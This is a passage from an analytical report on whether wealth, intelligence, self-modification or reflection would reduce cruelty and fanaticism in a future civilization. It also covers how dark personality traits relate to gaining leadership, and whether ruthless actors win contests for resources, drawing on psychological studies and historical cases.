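Every conqueror in the previous section lived in a world of hunger, disease and dangerous neighbours. A civilization able to settle other star systems could probably protect its members from all three. It might also make them far more intelligent and let them edit their own desires. If hardship, ignorance and uncontrollable impulses cause most cruelty and fanaticism, there might be few cruel people or fanatics left by the time anyone could claim a galaxy.

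### Herders on good and bad land

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, used a difference in soil to test whether hardship makes people more destructive. In 2009 they worked with 120 Nama herders in southern Namibia. On one side of the region, rocky ground lets rain soak in, and a hectare grows 400 to 800 kilograms of plants in a season. On the other side, a hectare grows less than 100 kilograms. Herders on both sides share a language, a religion and a way of life, and the two areas have similarly low population densities.

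The herders played a money-burning game once. Each received N$10, a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay N$1 to destroy N$5 of an anonymous partner's money. On the poor land 40% did so, compared with 23% on the better land. The herders also said whether they expected their partner to destroy their money. The reported percentages work out to these numbers of people:

| | Poor land | Better land |
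|---|---|---|
| Expected an attack | 15, of whom 14 destroyed money | 16, of whom 11 destroyed money |
| Did not expect one | 45, of whom 10 destroyed money | 44, of whom 3 destroyed money |

Herders on the poor land were no more suspicious of their partners than those on the better land. Most of the gap in destruction came from people who destroyed money without expecting an attack, so scarcity may increase the wish to harm and not just the fear of being harmed. But there were only 10 such people on the poor land and 3 on the better land, and the p-value for this difference was 0.06. The p-value for the overall gap was 0.04 on a one-sided test for more destruction on the poor land, and would be about 0.08 on a two-sided test.

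The evidence that scarcity causes the destruction is fairly good. People did not make the soil, and newcomers need permission to settle, so spiteful herders are unlikely to have gathered on the bad land. But the study compares two places, and any other difference between them could be responsible. *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), the published version, links the destruction to long-term exposure to scarcity. If that is right, people who suddenly became rich might not become less destructive right away.

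Conditions in this experiment were very different from those in a civilization with surplus galaxies. The "better" land is still semi-arid, and nearly a quarter of the people on it paid to hurt a neighbour. Relative wealth may also matter more than absolute wealth. Herders in the top third of their group by herd size destroyed money less often than those in the bottom third, although this result lost significance when Prediger and colleagues counted only people who lived mainly from farming. If the motive depends on rank, making everybody richer won't weaken it, because some people will still rank below others.

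More encouragingly, herders on the poor land gave as much to a shared fund as those on the better land. The people who destroyed money tended to give more than the others, so they don't look like a separate, malevolent type of person.

### Dark personality around the world

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*. They measured what they call the Dark Factor of Personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own ends at other people's expense and to believe that this is justified. Their online questionnaire includes the item "My own pleasure is all that matters". About 1.8 million people in 183 countries answered the questionnaire, and the researchers also analysed a separate sample of about 145,000 people from the 50 US states.

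The researchers combined figures on corruption, inequality, poverty and murder from 2000–2004 into one index for each country and state. They used figures from about 20 years before the survey so that selfish people were less likely to have caused the bad conditions. People scored higher on the Dark Factor in countries and states where conditions had been worse. *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) calls the effect small, while *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) calls it moderate. The effect was stronger among young people and in individualistic societies.

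The number of respondents makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone in a country gets the same score for social conditions, so the international comparison is between only 183 countries, which also differ in many other ways. The respondents were volunteers who wanted to learn about their own personality, and nobody knows how long they had lived where they were. Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern, because most people score below the middle of the scale and random answers therefore raise the local average.

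Even if the link is causal, abundance might not help much. It would end poverty, but it could leave inequality and corruption unchanged or make them worse. Because the index combines four parts, it can't show which of them matters. New York, one of the richest American states, had one of the highest average scores.

Security would remove the fear of attack that motivated much of the destruction in the earlier money-burning games, but it would also remove the fear of revenge, which can deter people from harming others.

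### What people fight over when they have enough

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch argued that as societies grow richer, people compete more for things whose value depends on others not having them, such as the best house in the district or the top job. Economic growth can't supply more of these. European aristocrats had plenty to eat, yet for centuries they killed one another in duels over insults.

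Abundance doesn't settle disputes about ultimate values. Osama bin Laden came from one of the richest families in Saudi Arabia. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited trained scientists in one of the world's richest countries. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that followers of fanatical movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. A larger income doesn't provide either, and more people might go looking for them if nobody needed to work.

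These examples show that such motives can survive wealth, but not that wealth strengthens them, and there is some evidence against that. Western Europeans fought long wars over religion when they were poor and have mostly stopped now that they are rich, although tolerance may have helped make them rich. As quarrels over food and land disappear, quarrels over status and creed will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if they become rarer too.

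The transition to abundance may be more dangerous than abundance itself. Althaus and his co-authors warn that very rapid technological change could fuel extremism, as the turmoil of Weimar Germany helped Hitler rise to power. If people allocated distant resources during such a period, the calming effects of wealth would come too late to influence their decisions.

### Intelligence

Intelligence appears to have little relation to the dark triad, which is the dark tetrad without sadism, so making people cleverer may not make them less cruel. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies and found that the correlation with intelligence was −0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) analyzed 48 samples and also found no consistent relation. It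 supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that very intelligent people tend to exploit others, nor the opposite idea, that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate.

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy were causal, and a drug raised everyone's IQ by 30 points (two standard deviations). The average psychopathy score would fall by only about 0.15 standard deviations. If 2% of people had counted as psychopaths before, about 1.4% would still score that high afterwards. Both they and the people trying to stop them would be more intelligent than before.

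The true effect could be larger. When Michels pooled the original data from seven of the studies, covering 966 people, the correlation was −0.32, which by the same arithmetic would cut 2% to about 0.35%. Michels gives more weight to the full analysis because it draws on far more studies. The effect could also be zero, since a correlation between people doesn't show what making one person cleverer would do, and nobody can test minds far beyond the human range.

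The negative link between intelligence and psychopathy also comes mainly from psychopathy's impulsive and criminal side. The manipulative and grandiose side seems unrelated to intelligence. Smarter people might therefore commit fewer muggings but just as many frauds, and a patient, convincing fraudster is more likely than a mugger to gain control of resources on the scale of a star system.

Sadism matters more here than the three traits in these analyses, but there is much less evidence about it. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, found a correlation of −0.24 between sadism and IQ in a sample of 701 people. That is mildly encouraging, but they also found a correlation of −0.20 for narcissism, far from the results of the two large analyses, so their sample may be unusual.

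A better understanding of other people's feelings doesn't guarantee sympathy, even if it might seem more useful than a high IQ. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a review of empathy in dark personalities, found that this ability had a correlation of −0.23 with psychopathy, −0.09 with Machiavellianism and about zero with narcissism. The migraine experiment suggested that sadists want their victims to be in real pain, and they might use a better understanding of pain to cause more of it.

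### Whether cruel people want to be cruel

People don't choose their urges, and many people with malevolent ones might remove them if they could. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the nature and measurement of dark traits, cites a 2023 study by Sharpe and colleagues in which people rated how likeable such traits were. Those with relatively high levels of the traits disliked them less than other people did, but on average still rated them below the middle of the scale. The essay adds that people who are unhappy with their own malevolent traits sometimes find it easier to behave better with a supportive therapist.

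That result is hopeful, but people can find a trait unlikeable without wanting to be rid of it. A businessman may agree that ruthlessness is unattractive and still think it made his career. The average may also hide a minority who like themselves as they are. Malignant narcissism, for example, is defined partly by a sadism that the person is comfortable with. *Selective Similarity Preference* found that people with darker personalities wanted partners who resembled them more closely in dark traits, which would be odd if they simply hated those traits.

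Althaus drew the same contrast in an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He wrote that some people with malevolent urges would change them if they could, while others endorse them and see empathy as weakness. He asked how many belong to the first group but gave no figure. The answer matters a great deal, and there seems to be no good estimate.

The power to change oneself would strengthen whichever desires a person already endorses, because people could remove the ones they are ashamed of, whether cruelty or pity. Heinrich Himmler, for example, would have had a use for a treatment that removed compassion. In 1943 he praised SS officers for staying hard at the sight of hundreds of corpses, and attributed the exceptions to human weakness.

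### The ruler who does not want to know

Preference idealization is the proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wish they were, rather than simply what they want now. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors doubt that this would reform fanatics, because fanatics often seem to want, above all, proof that they were right all along.

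Althaus and his co-authors imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people, and has let guards rape female prisoners before execution to make sure the women are damned. The person he wishes he were is probably even more devout. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were mostly right. They ask whether an AI that really cared about him would spare him that misery and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

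This example works better as a prediction of what the ruler would allow than of what he would want if he knew everything. The truth might make him miserable, but idealization is meant to find what he would want if fully informed, not to spare him misery. An AI could in principle work that out without him having to learn the truth.

The result could depend on the order of the steps. If the ruler first learned that his scripture was false, he might no longer wish to be more devout, but if he first became as devout as he wishes, no fact could change his mind. He would presumably insist on becoming more devout first, and he could because he owns the AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has made a similar point about people who would want an AI to promote their religion, "not to help me question it or revise it".

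Many people who are not fanatics also put other things ahead of evidence. Althaus and his co-authors cite surveys in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. Over half of Iranians and over 90% of Pakistanis said religion is always right when it conflicts with science. These respondents may have been expressing loyalty more than a considered view about knowledge, but their answers suggest that a long period of open-minded reflection would not appeal to everyone.

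The main reply is that fanatical creeds depend heavily on factual mistakes. The Nazis believed in a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist and thought Germans would starve without more land. Charles Freeman killed his daughter because he thought God had asked him to. Someone who wants unbelievers to suffer only because he believes God commands it would lose his reason if he learned there was no such command.

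Believers also leave, including some who never set out to question anything. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American group known for picketing funerals, and defended it on Twitter. An opponent there asked how the church could demand the death penalty for gay people when dead people cannot repent. She could not answer from her own beliefs, and in 2012 she left. Arthur Koestler, once a committed communist, left the party in 1938, during Stalin's show trials. Althaus and his colleagues themselves write that many fanatics can reform.

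But Phelps-Roper and Koestler kept running into people and events that contradicted their beliefs, whereas a ruler with a superintelligent AI could arrange never to hear a good objection again. Leaders also have more to lose by admitting a mistake than followers do. Hitler, Stalin and Mao never renounced their creeds, and Ashoka's remorse over Kalinga is famous partly because it is unusual.

Correcting factual mistakes would also do less to change retributivists. They can know everything about how a murderer's genes and childhood made him what he is and still think he ought to suffer. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell. Althaus and his co-authors cite this as evidence of how deep such feelings go. But Sapolsky has also argued that nobody has free will or deserves punishment, so his case is also evidence that people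 who still feel the desire for retribution can decide, because of what they know, not to act on it.

### Who would agree to become kinder

Moral enhancement means changing people's brains or genes to make them behave better, for instance by increasing their sympathy. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it was urgent, because improving intelligence alone would make it easier for a few bad people to do enormous harm. They also argued that a safe treatment should be compulsory, like education, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. The philosopher John Harris objected that people who cannot choose to do wrong are not really virtuous. Even if he is right, the treatment could still protect potential victims.

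Nobody yet knows how to change minds in ways that would weaken these motives, and adding sympathy might be a mistake. Fanatics are often already devoted to their own side. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin, a hormone associated with trust and affection, made Dutch men more cooperative towards their own group and readier to defend it against a threatening rival. Later research on oxytocin has given mixed results, so this finding may not hold up, but a treatment that strengthened loyalty could still make a fanatic worse. He would need more concern for outsiders or more doubt, both of which he considers wrong.

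Voluntary treatment would also reach the wrong people. Suppose 100 people have strong cruel wants, 80 of them are ashamed of this, and all 80 accept treatment. The number of cruel people would fall by 80%, a great success, but the remaining 20 would all approve of their cruelty. They are probably the ones who would have acted on it, since the other 80 were already fighting the urge.

Compulsory treatment would reach those 20, but someone would have to decide which desires count as cruel. The theocratic ruler would gladly use the technology on heretics. A tolerant government might use it well, but any later government could use it too. Screening people who seek great power would be less intrusive than treating everyone, although *What is malevolence?* notes that some people high in malevolent traits report having fooled even their therapists.

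### Averages and extremes

Suppose 10,000 people in a population of 10 billion, or one in a million, are extremely cruel. If cruelty follows a bell curve and some remedy moves everybody half a standard deviation towards kindness, only about 750 people will still be that cruel, a fall of more than 90%. This favours broad remedies such as wealth and security, because a moderate shift in the average can remove most of an extreme group.

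It works only if the remedy affects the extreme people as much as everyone else.

| How the remedy works | Extremely cruel people left |
|---|---|
| Moves everyone by half a standard deviation | about 750 |
| Cures the 80% who want a cure | 2,000 |
| Affects ordinary people only | 10,000 |

In the last row, surveys would still show a much kinder population, because 10,000 people out of 10 billion, or one in a million, have almost no effect on an average. The study by Zettler and colleagues compared such averages. The Namibian experiment was too small to be likely to include anyone that rare, and the participants who destroyed money with the least provocation gave up N$1 to make a neighbour lose N$5. Nobody has measured how wealth, intelligence or reflection affects the cruellest people.

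The last row seems too pessimistic for cruelty that comes from fear or poverty, but it could be about right for people who have examined their cruelty and approve of it. Abundance would also give each of them far more to spend. If a remedy reduced their number from 10,000 to 750 while each remaining person's wealth grew a thousandfold, the group would still control 75 times as much wealth as before.

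## Malevolent traits among leaders

Ten thousand extremely cruel people in a population of 10 billion would do limited damage if none of them had power beyond their own household. They would threaten distant star systems only if some of them gained positions that let them claim territory. Psychologists have looked for malevolent traits in managers, election candidates and dictators, though they assessed the dictators from afar.

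### Four traits with a common core

Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Machiavellians manipulate people to further long-term plans. Psychopaths are callous, feel little guilt and are often impulsive, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Psychologists call these four traits the dark tetrad and usually measure them by asking people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves.

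People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. When Muris and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2017, psychopathy and Machiavellianism correlated at 0.58, and narcissism correlated with each at between 0.3 and 0.4. *Selective Similarity Preference* found much the same pattern. Men in that study rated themselves higher than women did on every dark trait.

*The dark core of personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) attributes this overlap to a single underlying disposition called D, the Dark Factor from the earlier comparison of countries. The paper compares D to general intelligence. Someone high in D will probably have several dark traits, but which ones varies from person to person. A high D score doesn't show whether someone barely notices that he is hurting people, notices and doesn't care, or enjoys it.

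Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) built a questionnaire for D in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*. They collected 184 statements from tests of 12 dark traits, then used answers from about 159,000 visitors to their website to cut these to 70, with shorter versions of 35 and 16. At one stage, a single factor explained 27% of the variation in answers, and no other factor explained more than 3%.

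Scores on the new questionnaire also predicted behaviour. In one test, people could skip a tedious task by reporting that they had tossed two heads in a row, and nobody checked. High scorers cheated more (a correlation of 0.34). In another test, people could give up some of their own money to leave a stranger with even less. The correlation there was 0.22, so D explained only about 5% of the variation in this behaviour, which is close to spite.

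Some psychologists doubt that D is anything new. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* describes a rival view, that the common core of dark traits is just low honesty and humility, or low agreeableness. In *The Dark Factor of Personality and Honesty-Humility*, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues found that D shares about 66% of its variance with low honesty and humility, a correlation of about 0.8.

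The features specific to each dark trait matter more here than the name of the core they share. *On the (number of) aversive traits* points out that researchers can only see what is distinctive about one dark trait after removing what all of them share, and that the four traits of the tetrad may be too few to isolate what is shared. The distinctive feature of sadism is enjoyment of others' suffering, but most studies of leaders don't measure sadism.

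### Asking people whether they are cruel

Nearly all of these numbers come from self-reports, which work reasonably well when answers are anonymous and nothing depends on them. But a candidate for high office would know not to disagree with "It is hard for me to see someone suffering". Moshagen and colleagues also used only self-reports, and they warn that some people may have answered in ways that made them look good.

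Asking other people about someone's malevolent traits helps less than one might hope. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which 266 people at two German universities each collected ratings from three people who knew them. Their self-ratings correlated with the others' ratings at 0.46 for callousness but only 0.16 for the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism. In a study of 91 leaders and 264 of their subordinates, the correlation for psychopathy was 0.26. Even partners judge these traits badly. Among 259 couples, women tended to underrate their partners' psychopathy and were least accurate about manipulativeness, with a correlation of 0.32.

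Low agreement between leaders' self-ratings and their staff's ratings of them doesn't show which are wrong. A leader may be lying, or his staff may be guessing or bearing a grudge. But a trait that involves deceiving people should be especially hard to measure with either method, and the people who hide it best are probably the most likely to rise.

### How common the traits are

*What is malevolence?* estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder, the two clinical diagnoses closest to the dark traits, each affect about 2% of the population or more. It also reports that about 3% of people who take the D questionnaire online average at least 4 out of 5. A person could average 4 by agreeing with every malevolent statement and disagreeing with every kind one. Of more than 37,000 people, 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if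 it meant going to hell with them.

Estimates of how common these traits are depend heavily on how they are diagnosed. A review of 16 samples of adults put psychopathy at 4.5% across all tests, but at only 1.2% on a widely used checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. For narcissistic personality disorder, one analysis of 43,093 Americans found a rate of 6.2% when it required five of nine symptoms, with at least one causing problems at work or with other people. The rate in the same survey fell to 1.0% when researchers required every counted symptom to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule makes sense for deciding who needs treatment, but it excludes narcissists whose symptoms cause them little distress or impairment, and they may be more likely to become leaders.

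The 16.7% figure needs more caution. The statement refers to "some people", so a respondent thinking only of the man who killed her brother could honestly agree. Someone who clicked at random would agree 40% of the time, because two of the five answers count as agreement. If one respondent in ten did that, they would account for 4 of the 16.7 percentage points. But respondents have more reason to hide such a wish than to invent one.

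The respondents were also volunteers, and many visitors to the D website came because they had read about dark personalities in the news. Such samples can show that callous and vengeful answers are fairly common and which answers go together, but not how many people would act on such attitudes. They also contain almost no information about rare extremes, since even a random sample of 37,000 people would probably not include anyone from the cruellest one in a million.

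### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann argue from history that malevolent people often become leaders and do great harm. They note that Stalin repeatedly turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torture and had victims' relatives watch. They also cite Mao's biographers Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, who write that he enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had the hangings filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film repeatedly. All three leaders also spent enormous sums on getting people to worship them, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign of narcissism.

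They name seven other dictators, including Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Nicolae Ceaușescu. They are more careful about whether malevolent people are more common among leaders than elsewhere, saying only that such people "might even be overrepresented". One reason they suggest is that people with these traits want power and fame more than others do. Another is that the traits may help them get both, particularly during revolutions and other upheavals in which people reluctant to betray or murder are at a disadvantage.

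The evidence about Stalin, Mao and Hitler varies in quality. Stalin's instructions to use torture survive, so nobody doubts that he gave them. Many historians of China distrust Chang and Halliday's biography of Mao because they think it selects and stretches its sources to make him look as bad as possible. Speer lied for decades about his own part in Nazi crimes, and others in Hitler's circle contradicted his account of the film.

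Doctors have also done badly at judging politicians they have never met. In 1964 an American magazine asked psychiatrists whether the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit for the job. More than a thousand said he was not, though hardly any had examined him. He sued the magazine and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to diagnose public figures they have not examined.

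### Starting from the worst cases

A harder problem is that Althaus and Baumann start with men who caused catastrophes and then look for malevolence in them. They acknowledge in a footnote that historians and journalists may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good.

The method also leaves out malevolent leaders who committed no atrocities and ordinary leaders who did, so it cannot test whether malevolence makes atrocities more likely. Judgments made before the atrocities would also help, but the ones we have are mixed. Lenin warned the party in January 1923 that Stalin was too rude to be its general secretary and suggested replacing him. But Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and both Churchill and Truman thought that Stalin would keep his word. Althaus and Baumann reasonably use these mistakes to show how hard malevolence is to detect, but the mistakes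 equally show how much later judgments depend on hindsight.

Comparing leaders who held the same office helps show how much their character matters. Khrushchev and Gorbachev led the same party as Stalin, with broadly the same ideology, and killed far fewer people. Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine, but he released many political prisoners after Stalin's death. A leader's character therefore seems to matter a great deal, though people who are not unusually cruel will also kill when a cruel leader expects it. Circumstances had also changed, because Stalin's colleagues had lived in fear of him and did not want another ruler like him.

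To test whether individual rulers matter, Jones and Olken (2005), whom Althaus and Baumann cite, studied 57 leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, deaths whose timing had little to do with politics. Economic growth tended to change after the death of an autocrat but not after the death of a democratic leader. This is good evidence that who runs a dictatorship affects its growth, but the study doesn't show which traits made the difference.

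Hereditary rulers offer another way to test whether competition for power favours malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann point out that malevolence should be about as common among rulers chosen by birth as in the general population. If competition does favour malevolent people, men who fought their way to a throne should be crueller on average than men who inherited one. The test isn't perfect, because power itself may make people crueller, and princes grow up surrounded by it. Catastrophes can also occur under rulers who didn't have to compete for power. Leopold II inherited the throne of Belgium and presided over one of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

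### Expert ratings of politicians

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) uses ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of the personalities of 157 leaders who had competed in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. Nai and Toros classed 14 of the leaders as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. The scholars rated these 14 significantly higher than the other leaders on the three dark triad traits, and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability.

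The difference can't have been small, because in a simple comparison of 14 people with 143, the averages must differ by about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Real effects are often smaller than the first significant estimates of them, though, especially when one group is this small. ASCoR (2020), the research school at the University of Amsterdam where Nai works, notes exceptions to the average profile, such as Putin, who scored relatively high on strategic planning.

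It is much less clear that the experts were measuring personality. They knew that Duterte had encouraged the killing of drug suspects, and could hardly have ignored it when rating his callousness. If experts infer a leader's psychopathy from his policies, that inference creates the link between psychopathy and autocratic behaviour. Experts' dislike of a leader's politics could have a similar effect. The sample also excludes rulers such as Kim Jong Un, who face no real elections and are closer to the people Althaus and Baumann have in mind.

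Nai also asked whether malevolent traits help candidates win, using expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections. Candidates rated higher for psychopathy did better, but so did more conscientious candidates and those more open to new experiences. Extraverted candidates did worse. Success may also have influenced the ratings, since winning can make a politician look bold and ruthless. Candidates in national elections have already won many earlier contests, so the result does not show which traits help people become candidates.

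Politicians have occasionally rated their own traits. *What is malevolence?* reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a big gap, and it may understate the real difference, since candidates probably flatter themselves more than students do. But the candidates answered only six questions, and students are an odd comparison group because they differ from politicians in other ways, such as age.

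Dark traits in a leader are not always associated with harm. Experts tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population, and presidents with more grandiose narcissism also tend to rank higher for greatness, though historians may partly be rewarding self-promotion. But Gallagher and Allen found that presidents rated higher for altruism were less likely to use military force, which fits the idea that kinder leaders do less damage.

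### Who gets promoted

The data on ordinary workplaces are much better. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.07) and slightly less effective as leaders (about −0.04). The first correlation explains about half of one per cent of the variation in who becomes a leader.

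Organisations tended to tolerate psychopathic behaviour in men and penalise it in women. According to an SPSP article on the findings, the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but it is worrying that organisations don't seem to screen out psychopathic men at all. If selection worked well, the correlation for men should be clearly negative.

Narcissism has a stronger link with leadership. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, but no overall correlation between narcissism and being a good one. Extraversion explained the advantage, so narcissists seem to rise because they are sociable and assertive. Similarly, in a German survey of 1,526 adults cited in *What is malevolence?*, those who sought admiration were somewhat more likely to be supervising other people two years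 later. Those who scored high on the hostile side of narcissism, which involves putting rivals down, were not.

Researchers often measure managers' personalities after their promotion, so they can't tell whether unpleasant people rise or whether power makes people unpleasant. Cameron Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem in two studies published in 2020. They used personality tests that 671 people had taken as students, and found out about 14 years later how much power they had at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had no more power than others, whatever the culture of their organisation, while extraverts had more.

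Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous and made fewer allies, which held them back by about as much. These effects cancelled out in American workplaces, where employees can complain or resign, but they might not where allies are afraid to leave.

The psychologist Craig Neumann, in PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries*, goes further than Anderson and says that people with malevolent traits "do not get ahead" despite their cheating and manipulation. This is plausible on average, since impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison or homeless. But a few people with these traits may still do extremely well, and they are the ones who matter for this report.

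### How a weak link grows near the top

Suppose that scores for power and psychopathy each follow a bell curve in a population of 8 billion, and that the 8,000 most powerful people (one in a million) run the world. Those 8,000 average about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in power. If the correlation between the scores is 0.07, they average 0.07 × 4.95, or about 0.35, standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy. About 350 of them would then be among the most psychopathic 2% of humanity, compared with 160 (2% of the 8,000) if there were no correlation.

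| Correlation with power | Average among the 8,000 (in standard deviations) | Number in humanity's top 2% for the trait | Number in its top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 160 | 8 |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 350 | 24 |
| 0.16 | 0.79 | 800 | 80 |

So a link that would be barely noticeable in an office could double the number of highly psychopathic people at the very top and triple the number of extreme ones. With the correlation that Grijalva and colleagues found for narcissism, the most extreme narcissists would be ten times as common at the very top as in the general population, but would still make up only 1% of the people there.

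The calculation assumes that the correlation is the same at every level of the hierarchy, but nearly all the evidence comes from the lower and middle levels. The correlation could weaken or change sign near the top. Grijalva and colleagues found that moderately narcissistic leaders were the most effective, so if people promote leaders partly for their effectiveness, they might promote extreme narcissists less often than moderate ones. A voter or board might also accept a rather callous candidate but reject an extremely callous one. The average in the table would then stay above zero, but the number in the last column would fall below 8.

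The correlation also matters for this risk only if it reflects the harmful part of the trait. If narcissists rise only because they are outgoing, choosing the most powerful people selects strongly for sociability and only incidentally for contempt. Similarly, many of the 24 extreme psychopaths in the table might be indifferent to suffering rather than interested in it. The table leaves out the correlation between sadism and power, which matters most for intended cruelty, because nobody seems to have a comparable estimate of it.

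The correlation could also be much higher in some settings than in others. All the figures in the table come from studies in which most people worked for companies or other ordinary organisations, where promotion depends on interviews and appraisals. People rise to power very differently in a secret police force or a civil war, and 0.07 may badly underestimate how much callousness helps them there.

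## Whether ruthless actors win competitions for resources

Callousness could help a fighter in a civil war by giving him more options. He can shoot prisoners, break a truce or starve a city, and he can hold back when that works better. Ruthlessness in this sense is a readiness to use whatever means work, and a sadist, a fanatic or a patriotic general can all adopt it. If only the number of options mattered, ruthless people would never do worse than scrupulous ones. They often do, because others notice what they are willing to do and respond.

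### What ruthlessness gains

The tactics that only ruthless actors will use have often gained them less than one might expect. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions the Soviet Union's vast biological weapons programme, Iran's use of child soldiers in human wave attacks, and the lethal experiments of Nazi doctors and Japan's Unit 731. But the Soviet Union collapsed without gaining anything from its biological weapons, and Iran's war with Iraq ended with the border roughly where it had been before. Althaus and his co-authors concede that unethical experiments have never given anyone a large advantage.

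They also argue that fanatics make more credible threats, since a hateful zealot who threatens a world war is easier to believe than an affable prime minister. That sounds right, though pretending to be dangerous has a poor record. In October 1969 Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping the Soviets would think him reckless enough to use them and would press North Vietnam to make peace, but they did not. Nixon was bluffing, so a real zealot might have done better.

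The case that ruthless actors win is stronger when power is seized by force. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution all took power this way, and Hitler tried to before he turned to elections. Fanatics want total victory, trust one another and will die for the cause, all of which helps in a coup. But these examples include only fanatics who eventually took power. Ordinary ambition also produces plenty of coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, and worry more about what such people would do afterwards.

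Ruthless governments can also spend more on weapons, because they can ignore hungry citizens. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes, and North Korea probably spends around 25% of its GDP. But 25% of a $30 billion economy is only $7.5 billion, which a country with a $375 billion economy could match by spending 2%. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of the world's output. If they spent 1.8% of their output on defence and all other countries spent 3% of theirs, the democracies would still spend 1.8 times as much in total.

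Exploiting workers has a mixed record too. American slaveholders made large profits, while Stalin's labour camps apparently cost the state more than the prisoners earned. Prisoners work badly and need guards. Digital minds might need neither guards nor rest, so a future regime could gain more from forced labour than Stalin did. This would give ruthless owners an advantage over kind ones only if suffering made digital workers more productive.

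### What it costs

People avoid making deals with someone who breaks them. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments for computer programs, submitted by other people, in which each pair of programs met many times and could cooperate or cheat at each meeting. In the second tournament, which had 62 entries, 14 of the top 15 programs never cheated first, while 14 of the bottom 15 sometimes did. A clever ruthless player would therefore have behaved well, at least until the last meeting, when nobody could punish him. Settlers who leave for different galaxies may never meet again, in which case they could not punish each other for cheating just before they left.

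Fanatics find it especially hard to form coalitions, because they tend to see moderates as corrupt and rival fanatics as enemies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler attacked, which brought the Soviet Union into the war on Britain's side. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor then brought a reluctant United States together against the Axis. But groups that dislike each other can still cooperate when they need to. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea work together today despite sharing little ideology, and democracies have often helped brutal governments against a common enemy, as they helped Stalin.

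Ruthless regimes also lose talented people. Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis helped build the American atomic bomb, and many skilled workers have left Russia since 2022. The most repressive governments close their borders to prevent this, but people forced to stay may be less motivated to work.

Dogma makes mistakes harder to correct. Mao's farming theories caused a famine, and Nazi hostility to "Jewish physics" hurt Germany's nuclear programme, which also had far less money than the American one. But fanatics can make exceptions for whatever they need most. Stalin's government banned genetics in 1948, but called off a similar campaign against modern physics the next year, apparently because the scientists building its atomic bomb needed relativity and quantum mechanics. It had also stolen much of the bomb's design from the Americans.

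Evidence from wars suggests that open societies may be better at choosing which wars to start. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that since 1816 democracies had won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships. Most of that advantage disappeared when Alexander Downes later reanalysed the data, counting draws and separating countries that started wars from those that joined them.

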